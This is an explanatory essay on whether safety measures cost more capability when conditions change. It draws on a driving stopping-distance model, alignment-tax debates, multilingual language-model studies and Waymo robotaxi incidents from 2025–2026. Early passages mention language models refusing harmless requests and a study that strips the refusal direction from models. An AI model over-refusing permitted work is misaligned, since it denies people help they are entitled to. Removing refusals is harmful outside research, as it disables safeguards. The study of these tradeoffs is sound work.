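# Whether safety costs more capability when conditions change: evidence from driving, reinforcement learning, adversarial robustness and language models

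## What a safety-capability tradeoff is and how conditions could change it

A safety-capability tradeoff exists when making a system safer makes it worse at its task. A driverless car that slows down near pedestrians takes longer to deliver its passengers. A language model (an AI system that generates text) that refuses dangerous requests will usually refuse some harmless ones too. Engineers accept such losses when they are small, and they mostly measure them in normal conditions, meaning those for which they trained, calibrated or tested the system.

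People then tend to quote the resulting figure as the amount of capability lost to safety in general. For example, *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that its training method lowers most benchmark scores by less than 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes a filter against attempts to trick a model into harmful answers, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. Those figures come from benchmark questions and everyday requests, so they don't show how much the same measures would reduce capability on other kinds of requests. A natural hypothesis is that safety measures reduce capability only slightly in normal conditions but much more when conditions change. If so, a hospital or a transport authority that adopts a safety measure because of its benchmark results could first encounter the larger loss in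 an emergency, when the temptation to switch the measure off is strongest.

### The tradeoff curve

Suppose designers can choose among many possible systems for one task, and let π stand for any one of them. Under conditions D, each system has a capability C_D(π), in whatever unit suits the task, such as accuracy or trips served. It also has a level of safety S_D(π), such as the share of trips without a collision. The tradeoff curve gives the highest capability attainable under conditions D with safety of at least s:

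F_D(s) = max C_D(π), over all systems π with S_D(π) ≥ s

Raising s can only shrink the set of systems that qualify, so the curve never rises. The safety cost of a requirement s is the drop from the curve's starting point,

K_D(s) = F_D(s₀) − F_D(s),

where s₀ is a level so low that every system meets it. The marginal cost is the slope, −F_D′(s): the extra capability lost for a small further gain in safety.

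Both quantities compare systems under the same conditions. Hard conditions usually lower capability with or without a safety requirement. Even reckless drivers slow down in a blizzard, and that part of the delay isn't due to a safety requirement. The tradeoff is worse under hard conditions only if the capability gap between the unrestricted system and the safe one widens.

*SafeMind* (2026) measures a curve of this kind for a four-legged walking robot by varying a single parameter that sets how cautious the robot's controller is. Raising it in three steps cut the rate of safety violations from 1.82% to 0.93%, then 0.58%, then 0.41%. The robot's tracking error grew from 2.4 cm to 2.7, 2.9 and 3.3 cm. Each percentage point of violations avoided added about 0.3 cm of error at the start of the range and about 2.4 cm at the end. Each tracking figure has a margin of error of 0.2 cm, so these slopes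 are rough, but the paper also describes a "knee" in the curve, beyond which extra caution brings diminishing returns.

The same controller becomes more cautious as its uncertainty grows. In unfamiliar terrain it would therefore move towards the steep end of the curve, and each gain in safety would reduce capability more, even if the curve itself had not shifted.

### A worked example: stopping within sight

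Driving offers a case simple enough to calculate. Take the rule that a car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. With a reaction time t, a road friction coefficient μ and gravitational acceleration g, a car at speed v needs a distance of vt + v²/(2μg) to stop. Setting that equal to the sight distance d and solving for v gives the highest safe speed:

v = μg (√(t² + 2d/(μg)) − t)

The table uses a reaction time of 1 second and a road with a speed limit of 50 km/h.

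| Conditions | Sight distance | Friction | Highest safe speed | Speed lost to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, dry | 100 m | 0.7 | 111 km/h | none |
| Clear, wet | 100 m | 0.4 | 88 km/h | none |
| Fog, dry | 20 m | 0.7 | 40 km/h | 10 km/h (20%) |
| Fog, wet | 20 m | 0.4 | 33 km/h | 17 km/h (34%) |

On a clear, dry day, the stopping rule would allow 111 km/h, but the speed limit is 50 km/h. The rule is then a slack constraint, a requirement the car would meet anyway, so it doesn't slow the car. In fog on a wet road, the same rule reduces the car's speed by a third. An engineer who measured the speed lost to the rule on a thousand clear days would get zero every time and still not know how much the rule slows the car in fog.

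On a dry road, sight distance can shrink from 100 m to about 28 m before the rule slows a car travelling at the limit, so conditions can get much worse without any warning from the figures for lost speed. The changes also interact. A wet road alone doesn't slow the car and fog alone slows it by 10 km/h, but together they slow it by 17 km/h.

The speed lost to each extra metre of safety margin also depends on conditions. Suppose a stricter version of the rule requires some clearance between the stopped car and the limit of its sight. In the clear, dry case, the car can leave up to 72 metres of clearance without slowing down, but in wet fog the first metre lowers its speed by about 1.1 km/h.

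The example shows that a tradeoff can be flat in normal conditions and steep elsewhere, because a slack constraint begins to bind. It is not evidence that AI systems in general follow this pattern. Safety training changes a language model's parameters, which may reduce its capability on every input, including ordinary ones. In that case the constraint was never slack, and a change in conditions could make the loss larger or smaller.

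### How conditions differ from those in testing

Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between normal conditions and those a system meets in use. For a system that predicts a label y from an input x, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes this as P_train(x, y) ≠ P_deploy(x, y), meaning that inputs and labels occur together with different probabilities in training and in use. The inputs may be new, or they may look the same as before but have different correct labels, in which case a check for unusual inputs would miss the shift.

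A safety measure can still work when inputs shift between training and testing. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorted harmful prompts by type and found that categories each making up less than 5% of the training data accounted for 39% of the test prompts. In those rare categories, the paper's training schedule still cut the rate of harmful responses from 29.7% to 7.5%.

For systems that act in the world, the dynamics can also change, so that the same action in what looks like the same situation has a different result, as when a car brakes on ice. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) studies agents in environments whose dynamics change through parameters the agents cannot observe directly. Sensors, permissions and the behaviour of other people or machines can change as well. An agent can also cause a shift itself,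 because its actions determine which situations it meets next.

An adversary is someone who picks inputs because they make the system fail. Such inputs would almost never occur by chance, so good average performance is little evidence that the system can handle them. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) treats attacks on language models as a form of distribution shift and measures the size of the shift by the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another.

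*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* finds no general rule that a larger shift in conditions brings more risk when the kind of shift is unspecified. The outcome depends on which features changed and whether safe behaviour relied on them. A change confined to rare but serious cases can do great harm while average scores hold steady.

### Three meanings of "steeper"

The statement that the tradeoff gets steeper under shift can mean three different things:

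- *Rising cost*: the same safety measure takes away more capability than it did in normal conditions.
- *Fading protection*: the same measure costs about as much as before but delivers less safety.
- *A worse curve*: the best attainable combination of safety and capability has deteriorated, so that even an ideal designer would have to give up more capability for the same level of safety. In symbols, K_D(s) is larger under the new conditions.

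Suppose a car's only safety measure is a fixed cap of 50 km/h. In wet fog, the cap adds no more time to the trip than before, but it protects passengers less, because the car needs 38 m to stop and can detect obstacles only 20 m ahead. This is fading protection. A cruder rule slows the car to 30 km/h whenever the wipers are on. On a wet road with 100 m of visibility, this rule makes the car drive 20 km/h slower, although it could safely drive at 50 km/h. The rule now sacrifices more speed, but the tradeoff curve hasn't moved, because the loss comes from the designers' poor choice of rule. In wet fog the curve itself is worse, because no rule for choosing speed would let this car drive at 50 km/h and still stop in time. Only a change to the car, such as adding a radar that works in fog, would help.

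These problems have different remedies. A badly fitting rule needs a better rule, and fading protection needs to be strengthened. A worse tradeoff curve requires new technology or a decision about which loss to accept. Evidence for one of these meanings is not evidence for another, so each case must be classified before it can count for or against the hypothesis.

A worse curve is the hardest of the three to establish, because F_D(s) is a maximum over every system that designers could build and an experiment compares only a few. The best system tested shows only that the curve is at least that high. If every tested method does badly under shift, the task may not allow better performance, or nobody may have tried the right method yet.

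Comparisons between languages show how easily the meanings are confused. Developers do most safety training in English, so other languages can serve as unfamiliar conditions. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) made a second version of each of four openly available language models by removing the internal direction that produces refusals. They gave both versions harmless requests that sound dangerous, in English and five other languages. Another model judged which answer was more helpful, and the safety cost was the share of comparisons that the modified version won.

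In most of the models, Chinese speakers got nearly the same gain in safety as English speakers but lost more helpfulness. In most of the other languages, speakers lost more helpfulness and were also less well protected. Qwen3-32B was an apparent exception, with a helpfulness loss of 57.4% in English and only 44.1% in Arabic. Yoon and colleagues attribute the lower figure to safeguards that failed to engage outside English. A smaller loss of helpfulness can therefore result from weaker protection, so the loss is hard to interpret without a safety figure for the same language. None of these results shows that Arabic or Thai has a worse tradeoff curve, since better safety training in those languages might close the gap.

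Protection can also weaken when the language stays the same. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that, on tests of autonomous work, models trained on documents about AI alignment were indistinguishable from models trained without them.

### The alignment tax

AI researchers usually call a safety cost an "alignment tax" or "safety tax". Wiktionary traces the first term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". By alignment he meant that an AI system robustly tries to do what its user wants. He credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term points to a 2017 page by Yudkowsky, whose title states that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad human-level abilities) adds significant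 development time.

The original idea was about time and effort as much as performance. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on OpenAI's early instruction-following models, treats these as separate taxes. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model, a development tax is the expense of the alignment work, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay. The tradeoff curve shows only the performance tax. Leike suggests measuring this tax by the extra computation an aligned model needs to regain the lost performance. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.

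In practice researchers mostly subtract one benchmark score from another. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write the tax as

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_pre; D_eval) − Φ(θ_safe; D_eval),

where Φ is a score, θ_pre and θ_safe are the model before and after safety training, and D_eval is the set of test questions. The test set appears in the definition, so the number belongs to that set, and another set may give another number. Yoon and colleagues add a reason to expect the difference to be large. Ordinary benchmark questions rarely trigger a model's safety mechanisms, so what they pick up is mainly side effects of the training, such as forgotten knowledge. The cost of a safeguard in action goes largely unmeasured. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise ties findings about the tax to particular training and evaluation protocols, and recommends measuring safety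 and usefulness together over assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

### Whether the tax must exist

*Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early debate took place, describes two extremes. With "No Tax", aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With "Max Tax", alignment removes all performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

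In October 2021 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that some tradeoff between safety and capability is inevitable. Byrnes pictured a dial with "more safe but less capable" at one end and "less safe but more capable" at the other, and gave examples that do not depend on any particular technology. Testing a system before release takes staff and computing power away from building the next one. Some testing improves the product, but careful developers will test more than that requires. Requiring humans to understand and approve an AI's plans slows it down. Withholding money and internet access limits both what it can achieve and the damage it can do. Byrnes concluded that researchers should stop rejecting safety proposals merely for having such a dial, and should ask how large the "tax" is, meaning how much extra time or money a safe system needs to match an unsafe one. The worst case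 is an infinite tax, where no amount is enough.

A more abstract argument, also from LessWrong, is that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, there is another agent that achieves more of it unsafely. Part of this is true by definition, because allowing unsafe agents leaves the safe ones available and so cannot lower the best achievable result. F_D(s) never rises for the same reason. Allowing them improves the best result only if the safety requirement binds. Under a 50 km/h limit on a clear day, for example, a car gains nothing by dropping the stopping rule. Neither argument gives the size of the loss or a reason for it to stay the same when conditions change.

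A view that conflicts with both is that safety work can raise capability, which would make the tax negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a LessWrong essay from September 2024, relies mainly on the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers adopted RLHF because it made models more useful as well as less toxic. The essay quotes 2022 work by the AI company Anthropic in which only models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters showed a tax. Leike cites a comparison in which people preferred answers from an instruction-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no instruction training.

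*against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023) explains how a constraint can add value. Capability has many parts, and a raw language model can produce an enormous range of text, very little of it useful. Training narrows that range to the useful part. The essay also argues that there is no demand for some abilities. Nobody today would pay for an AI that plans billions of years ahead, so forbidding such planning sacrifices practically nothing. In tradeoff-curve terms, this is another slack constraint. As with the stopping rule, the question is whether it would stay slack if the forbidden ability were needed.

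The weakness in the RLHF evidence is that it uses the raw model as the baseline. RLHF trains a model to follow instructions and avoid harm in one process, so the gains over the raw model may come entirely from instruction-following rather than from safety training. A model trained only to be helpful would be a better baseline. Leike concedes a similar point when he notes that the preference for the smaller model leaves out content restrictions, which may have their own alignment tax.

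Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish the curve from the particular models on or below it. By definition, moving along the curve towards more safety never increases capability. A measured alignment tax, however, is the difference in capability between two actual models. If the original model lies below the curve, training can improve both its safety and its capability, which makes the tax negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* accepts that choices between a little more performance and a little more safety will remain, but argues that good techniques can move the whole curve outwards.

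Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, puts this into geometry. The theory assumes that safety and capability each correspond to a direction in the space of a model's internal representations, with an angle α between them. Training can shift the representation by a distance of at most B. If ΔC is the resulting change in capability, the greatest possible gain in safety is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

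If capability is held fixed (ΔC = 0), safety can still rise by B sin α. When the angle between the two directions is 60°, the largest possible safety gain, B, comes with a capability gain of 0.5B, which is a negative tax. At 120° the directions partly oppose each other. Safety can still rise by 0.87B without reducing capability, but gaining the remaining 0.13B reduces capability by 0.5B, so the loss is concentrated in the last part of the safety gain, much as with the walking robot.

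Under Young's theory, the tax could also depend on conditions. The theory divides the tax into a part that shrinks as models grow and an irreducible part determined by the structure of the data and the demands of the tasks. Different data could therefore change the angle. This inference needs measurements to support it, because the theory assumes a simplified linear picture of how models store concepts.

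### Earlier work on a tax that varies

The closest forerunner of the hypothesis is Cotton-Barratt's *Safety tax functions* (2024), in which the safety tax varies with how powerful a technology has become. The tax is the ratio of investment in safety to investment in capability that would keep the technology safe. Some problems have a lasting solution, such as fire-resistant materials for buildings, and the required tax then levels off. Others, such as computer security, need continuing effort. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for a typical technology to rise to a peak and then fall, and considers the height and suddenness of that peak the main obstacles to coordination. A society that had only ever needed a low tax would be badly placed to meet a sudden high one. In this model the tax changes with the technology's power, but a distribution shift can affect a system whose power has not changed.

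No one appears to have tested across several fields whether safety reduces capability more when conditions change. Existing tests each cover a single field. Yoon and colleagues compare languages, and *Adaptive Shielding* compares agents inside and outside their training environments. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning ability suffers more the further the safety-training data lie from what the model would itself have written, but there the training data change while the conditions of use stay the same. Fields are hard to compare partly because they lack a common unit, and a point of benchmark accuracy cannot be converted into kilometres per hour. A comparison has to rely on the direction of the change, its size relative to the loss of capability in normal conditions, and whether capability or safety declined.

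## Waymo's robotaxis in blackouts, floods and construction zones

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis ("robotaxis") in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas. Their capability is measured by how many trips they serve and how long those trips take. Safety means avoiding crashes and keeping clear of ambulances, firefighters and road crews. Between December 2025 and November 2026, the cars encountered a large power cut, flooded streets and closed freeway lanes. Such conditions make up very little of the driving on which Waymo's safety record is based.

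### Crash rates and the cost of caution in ordinary service

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes a running comparison of their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
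|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Average human drivers covering the same distance would have had 55 more serious crashes and 841 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars. The gap is widest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. It is much narrower for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 compared with an expected 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, so the 88 include cases where another driver hit a robotaxi from behind.

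Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that operators of automated cars must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The crash rates for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo's cars run. Because some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the human rates towards the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the data and uses methods from peer-reviewed papers.

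The result applies only to surface streets in places without appreciable snow, since the human rates exclude freeways and none of the five areas is snowy. The weighting adjusts for location but not for time of day. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who drive drunk. These limits are unlikely to explain a gap of 95%.

Waymo publishes no matching figure for how much capability caution takes away, such as minutes added to journeys, trips refused or hours of service lost. The crash rates can't be used to estimate this loss, because they compare Waymo's cars with human drivers rather than with less cautious robotaxis.

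In ordinary service, one way safety reduces capability is by limiting the operating domain, meaning the places, weather and road types in which the cars may run. Waymo had driven on California's highways for years before it offered the public freeway rides in November 2025, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Until then, a passenger crossing Los Angeles had to take surface streets, and nobody has published how much time this added. Without a figure for ordinary conditions, Waymo's record can show whether safety reduced capability more in unusual conditions, but not how many times more.

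### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis as a passenger service, later asked Waymo why some of its cars had stopped in traffic lanes and intersections. Waymo answered in a filing dated 30 January 2026.

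A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. In some cases, according to Waymo (2026), the car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, and it stays where it is until the worker answers, usually promptly. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published after the outage, that it had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

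A car that misjudges a dark junction could drive into crossing traffic. The check reduces that risk and delays the car by only a few seconds, as long as a worker is available to answer.

Some traffic signals had failed by noon, but for the first few hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 3 PM Waymo began calling cars back to their depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 PM the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume, and remote workers took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM Waymo suspended its ride service and worked faster to park the cars or bring them back. Service resumed the next day, except in areas still without power.

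Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a "stoppage event", in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Together, the stops lasted more than 53 hours, but Waymo has not published the exact total.

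Waymo said its cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at a dark signal, there were more than four successful crossings for each long stop.

City officials gave their own account at a public hearing on 2 March 2026. According to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times, which fits the company's figure of just under 4% of stops. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City staff also complained that Waymo was slow to answer, in one case taking almost an hour. The number of stalled robotaxis in the summary is over 1,500, but only 829 were in the area, so this appears to be the number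 of stops, not cars.

Waymo objects to using the 1,593 stops as a measure of its effect on traffic. Some were caused by erratic human driving, congestion or ordinary waits, such as behind another stationary vehicle, rather than by dark signals. The company also notes that nobody can tell whether a car needed help without reviewing each stop. Both points suggest that the total overstates the effect of the confirmation check. But the two-minute threshold lowers the total by excluding shorter waits.

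Human drivers lost time that evening too. Police directed traffic at some intersections, and the city's Department of Emergency Management advised residents to stay home, which Waymo gave as one reason for suspending its service. A robotaxi with no confirmation check would also have been slow, and might have stopped running at the same hour. Only the extra delay caused by the check counts as capability lost to safety. No published figure measures that delay separately, though Waymo connects the backlog of confirmation requests with the stationary cars.

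Waiting did not keep everyone safe either, because a car stopped in a lane is unlikely to hit anyone but can hold up an ambulance. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith connects this problem to SAE J3016, the industry standard that defines levels of driving automation. Under the standard, a highly automated car that cannot continue should reach a "minimal risk condition". Smith had spent four years pressing for minimum requirements for what counts as one. If a car awaiting help pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he writes, it arguably belongs at level 3 rather than the more autonomous level 4.

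### How a few seconds' wait can become half an hour

Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote workers it has per car. A calculation with invented numbers can still show how a check that barely slows a fleet on most days can sometimes stop it.

Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds for an average check. Together they can clear 40 requests a minute. Requests arrive at random, and some checks take longer than others. In a standard queueing model, the average wait before a worker picks up a request is

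W = P / (m − r),

where r is the number of requests per minute, m is the number the workers can clear per minute, and P is the probability that a new request finds every worker busy. The formula holds only while r is smaller than m.

| Requests per minute | Share of staff time in use | Average wait for a worker |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | well under 1 second |
| 36 | 90% | 8 seconds |
| 38 | 95% | 23 seconds |
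| 60 | 100% | no stable average; 30 minutes for a request made after an hour |

At 20 requests a minute, a new request almost always finds a free worker. At 38 requests a minute, the average car still waits less than half a minute. At 60 requests a minute, the workers fall behind by 20 every minute. After an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue waits 30 minutes. If requests then dropped back to 20 a minute, the workers would need another hour to catch up.

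Spare staff time hides the limit here, as clear sight did in the stopping-distance example. Wait times recorded at 20 requests a minute would not show that a little over 40 a minute would overwhelm the workers.

The model leaves out the fact that a waiting car sends no new requests, so 829 cars could never have 1,200 requests open at once. With the same 20 workers, the average wait for a fleet of that size would be at most about 21 minutes. But the model also leaves out the way stationary cars slow the traffic around them, including other robotaxis. Smith notes that images from the blackout show some of Waymo's cars blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Smith also speculates that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Wireless communications might also have failed, Smith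 adds, or cars might have rejected the advice they received. In its later account, Waymo pointed to the number of requests.

A modest reduction in requests can remove most of the delay. In the invented example, cutting requests from 60 a minute to 36 turns a growing backlog into an average wait of 8 seconds. After the blackout, Waymo gave its staff a way to mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context so that they request fewer checks. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also alerts staff so they can respond sooner.

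Fewer checks give remote workers fewer chances to catch a car's mistake. If the workers almost never told a car not to go, the checks added delay and very little safety. But if they did so regularly, the new rule gives up some protection for faster travel. Waymo hasn't published how often they did, so outsiders can't tell whether the new rule is simply better than the old one or a different compromise between safety and speed.

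### Driving into floodwater

In spring 2026 Waymo's cars began to fail in the opposite way, by continuing when they should have stopped. On 20 April an empty car detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It slowed down but drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The recall meant changing how the cars operate, and no private owners had to return them because Waymo owns them all.

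The defect affected faster roads, where a car might detect a flooded lane but slow down when it should have stopped. Slowing down is sensible for most hazards because it gives the car more time to react, but it is not enough when the road ahead is impassable, since a car can lose control in deep water even at low speed. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, but the recall report does not state whether this was why the cars kept moving.

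From 20 April, as a first remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It was still developing a final remedy when it submitted the report in May.

The exclusion did not prevent a second case on 20 May, when an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road during storms in Atlanta and got stuck. By the next day Waymo had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and service in San Antonio was already paused, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. The company halted service in Dallas and Houston ahead of forecast storms, Quartz (2026) reported.

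### Driving into freeway construction zones

The freeway failures began in Phoenix, where Waymo cars drove past signs for a closed ramp and into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' ability to recognize closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains this chronology, which Waymo supplied. The resulting recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

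Waymo gave two causes, which could occur together. The cars might fail to recognise a construction zone, or they might enter it by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", in which case one safety measure would override another.

In a simplified example, driving software gives every hazard a penalty and chooses the path with the lowest total. The penalty for passing close to a fast-moving truck is 10, and the penalty for crossing a line of cones is 6. On an ordinary freeway, the car can usually avoid both, so it doesn't matter which penalty is larger. Where cones narrow the road and traffic bunches together, the car may be unable to avoid both, and it drives through the cones because that penalty is lower. Tests on open freeways would not reveal that the penalty for crossing the cones should have been the larger one. The report does not describe Waymo's actual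 calculation, which is surely more complicated.

The remedy changed how the cars recognize construction zones and how they prioritize them over other hazards. It also makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in such a zone. Slowing down could slightly reduce performance in normal driving, because any false alarm would slow the car on an open freeway. Waymo has given no figure for false alarms.

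### California's freeway ban

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and confirmed two days later that it had suspended rides on all US freeways. It began installing the new software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. The return seems to have been gradual, since Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, still described it as new on 29 July.

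On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back all the traffic behind them in a traffic break. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

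California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The order covered Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

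The company then paused freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the California order did not apply. It kept offering rides on surface streets and testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. To regain access, Waymo must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV set no date for a decision.

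These incidents do not contradict Waymo's published crash rates, which show 95% fewer serious crashes. The rates cover surface streets, and the incursions happened on freeways. The rates also count only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, so they are not affected when a car blocks an ambulance or drives through a work zone without hitting anyone.

### Buying safety by leaving the road

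In most of these cases, Waymo restored safety by withdrawing from part of its operating domain. This is simple and reliable because cars that are kept off the road can't drive into floodwater. It removes all of the cars' capability in the excluded conditions without reducing it elsewhere.

Shutdowns can look minor when averaged over a year. A service that closed on five stormy days a year would lose only 1.4% of its days, but a passenger who needed a ride on one of those days would have no service. Shutdowns also affect the safety record, because Waymo's cars drive no miles during a suspension while human drivers' crashes in the storm still count towards the human average. The comparison therefore favours an operator that suspends service in bad weather, although a few days a year could not produce a gap of 95%.

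November's storms in San Francisco show that it matters when Waymo withdraws its cars. Waymo had tracked the forecast and reduced its fleet before heavy rain on 18 November, but it paused the service only at around 11 AM, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. By then, one car was disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reported that another had stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes.

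Five days later, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 AM, before the next storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that the company cited forecasts of an atmospheric river (a long band of very moist air that brings heavy rain), exceptionally high tides and official safety advisories. Stopping early kept cars from getting stranded, but Waymo also gave up trips at times and on streets that might have stayed dry. It had also paused Bay Area service on 25 December 2025, after a flash-flood warning.

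Safety precautions account for only part of the lost service, because even a reckless robotaxi could not complete every trip. It would stall on a street under deep water and fail to deliver its passenger, so stopping at the water's edge doesn't reduce the number of completed trips. The precautions reduce service only on streets that were still passable and that Waymo left unserved. If the cars could tell passable streets from flooded ones and find a way around the flooded ones, Waymo could keep much of its service running in a storm. Waymo suspends the whole service because the cars can't do this reliably enough.

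The harm from suspending service also depends on how much people need to travel. Before the storm of 23 November, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked residents to avoid nonessential travel and thanked Waymo for its decision. Losing a taxi service for a day does little harm when officials want people off the roads. It would do more in an evacuation, especially if many households had given up their cars. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that account for mass dependence on automated vehicles, overwhelmed remote workers and lost communications.

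Others can also make the company withdraw its cars, as the freeway ban shows. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that new California rules let local officials use geofencing, a virtual boundary on the cars' maps, to limit access to certain areas during emergencies. A boundary around a fire, for example, would keep robotaxis out of firefighters' way without stopping service in the rest of the city.

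### Which kind of steeper tradeoff the events show

When conditions change, a safety measure can reduce capability more than before, it can protect less, or the best achievable combinations of safety and capability can get worse. The first two fit most of what happened to Waymo.

| Event | What the cars did | What gave way | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout, December 2025 | Waited in traffic for confirmation | Service and emergency access | Rising cost and fading protection |
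| Flooded roads, April and May 2026 | Drove into the water | Safety | Fading protection |
| Freeway construction zones, April to November 2026 | Entered closed lanes | Safety | Fading protection |
| Flooded street, 18 November 2026 | Stopped and blocked a lane | Service | Rising cost |
| Suspensions and freeway pauses | Stayed off the affected roads | Service | Rising cost |

The blackout is the clearest example of safety reducing capability more when conditions change. Waymo used the same check on the evening of 20 December as on a quiet day, and only the conditions were different. The check also protected people less well, because cars that stopped for safety got in the way of an ambulance and fire crews. Capability and safety fell together, whereas in a simple trade-off one would rise as the other fell.

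In the floods of April and May and in the construction zones, the cars' own caution reduced their capability no more than before. They kept moving, which put people on or near the road at greater risk. Service was lost afterwards, when Waymo or the state imposed restrictions. The same problem would therefore appear first as weaker protection in the cars' behaviour and later as lost service in the company's trip records.

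A human driver who meets floodwater can often turn round, change lanes or take another street, instead of driving in or blocking the road as Waymo's cars did. A robotaxi that did the same would be both safer and more useful. The failures therefore show that Waymo's software was below the best that a driver could achieve, not that the tradeoff curve itself got worse. There is also no evidence that the car on Oak Street stopped because of the changes that followed the April recall.

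### Whether software updates explain the failures

Another explanation is that these were ordinary engineering gaps, which Waymo finds and closes one at a time. On this view, Waymo had left an old rule in place, put two hazards in the wrong order and chosen a poor response to water. Caution would not inherently reduce capability more in unusual conditions.

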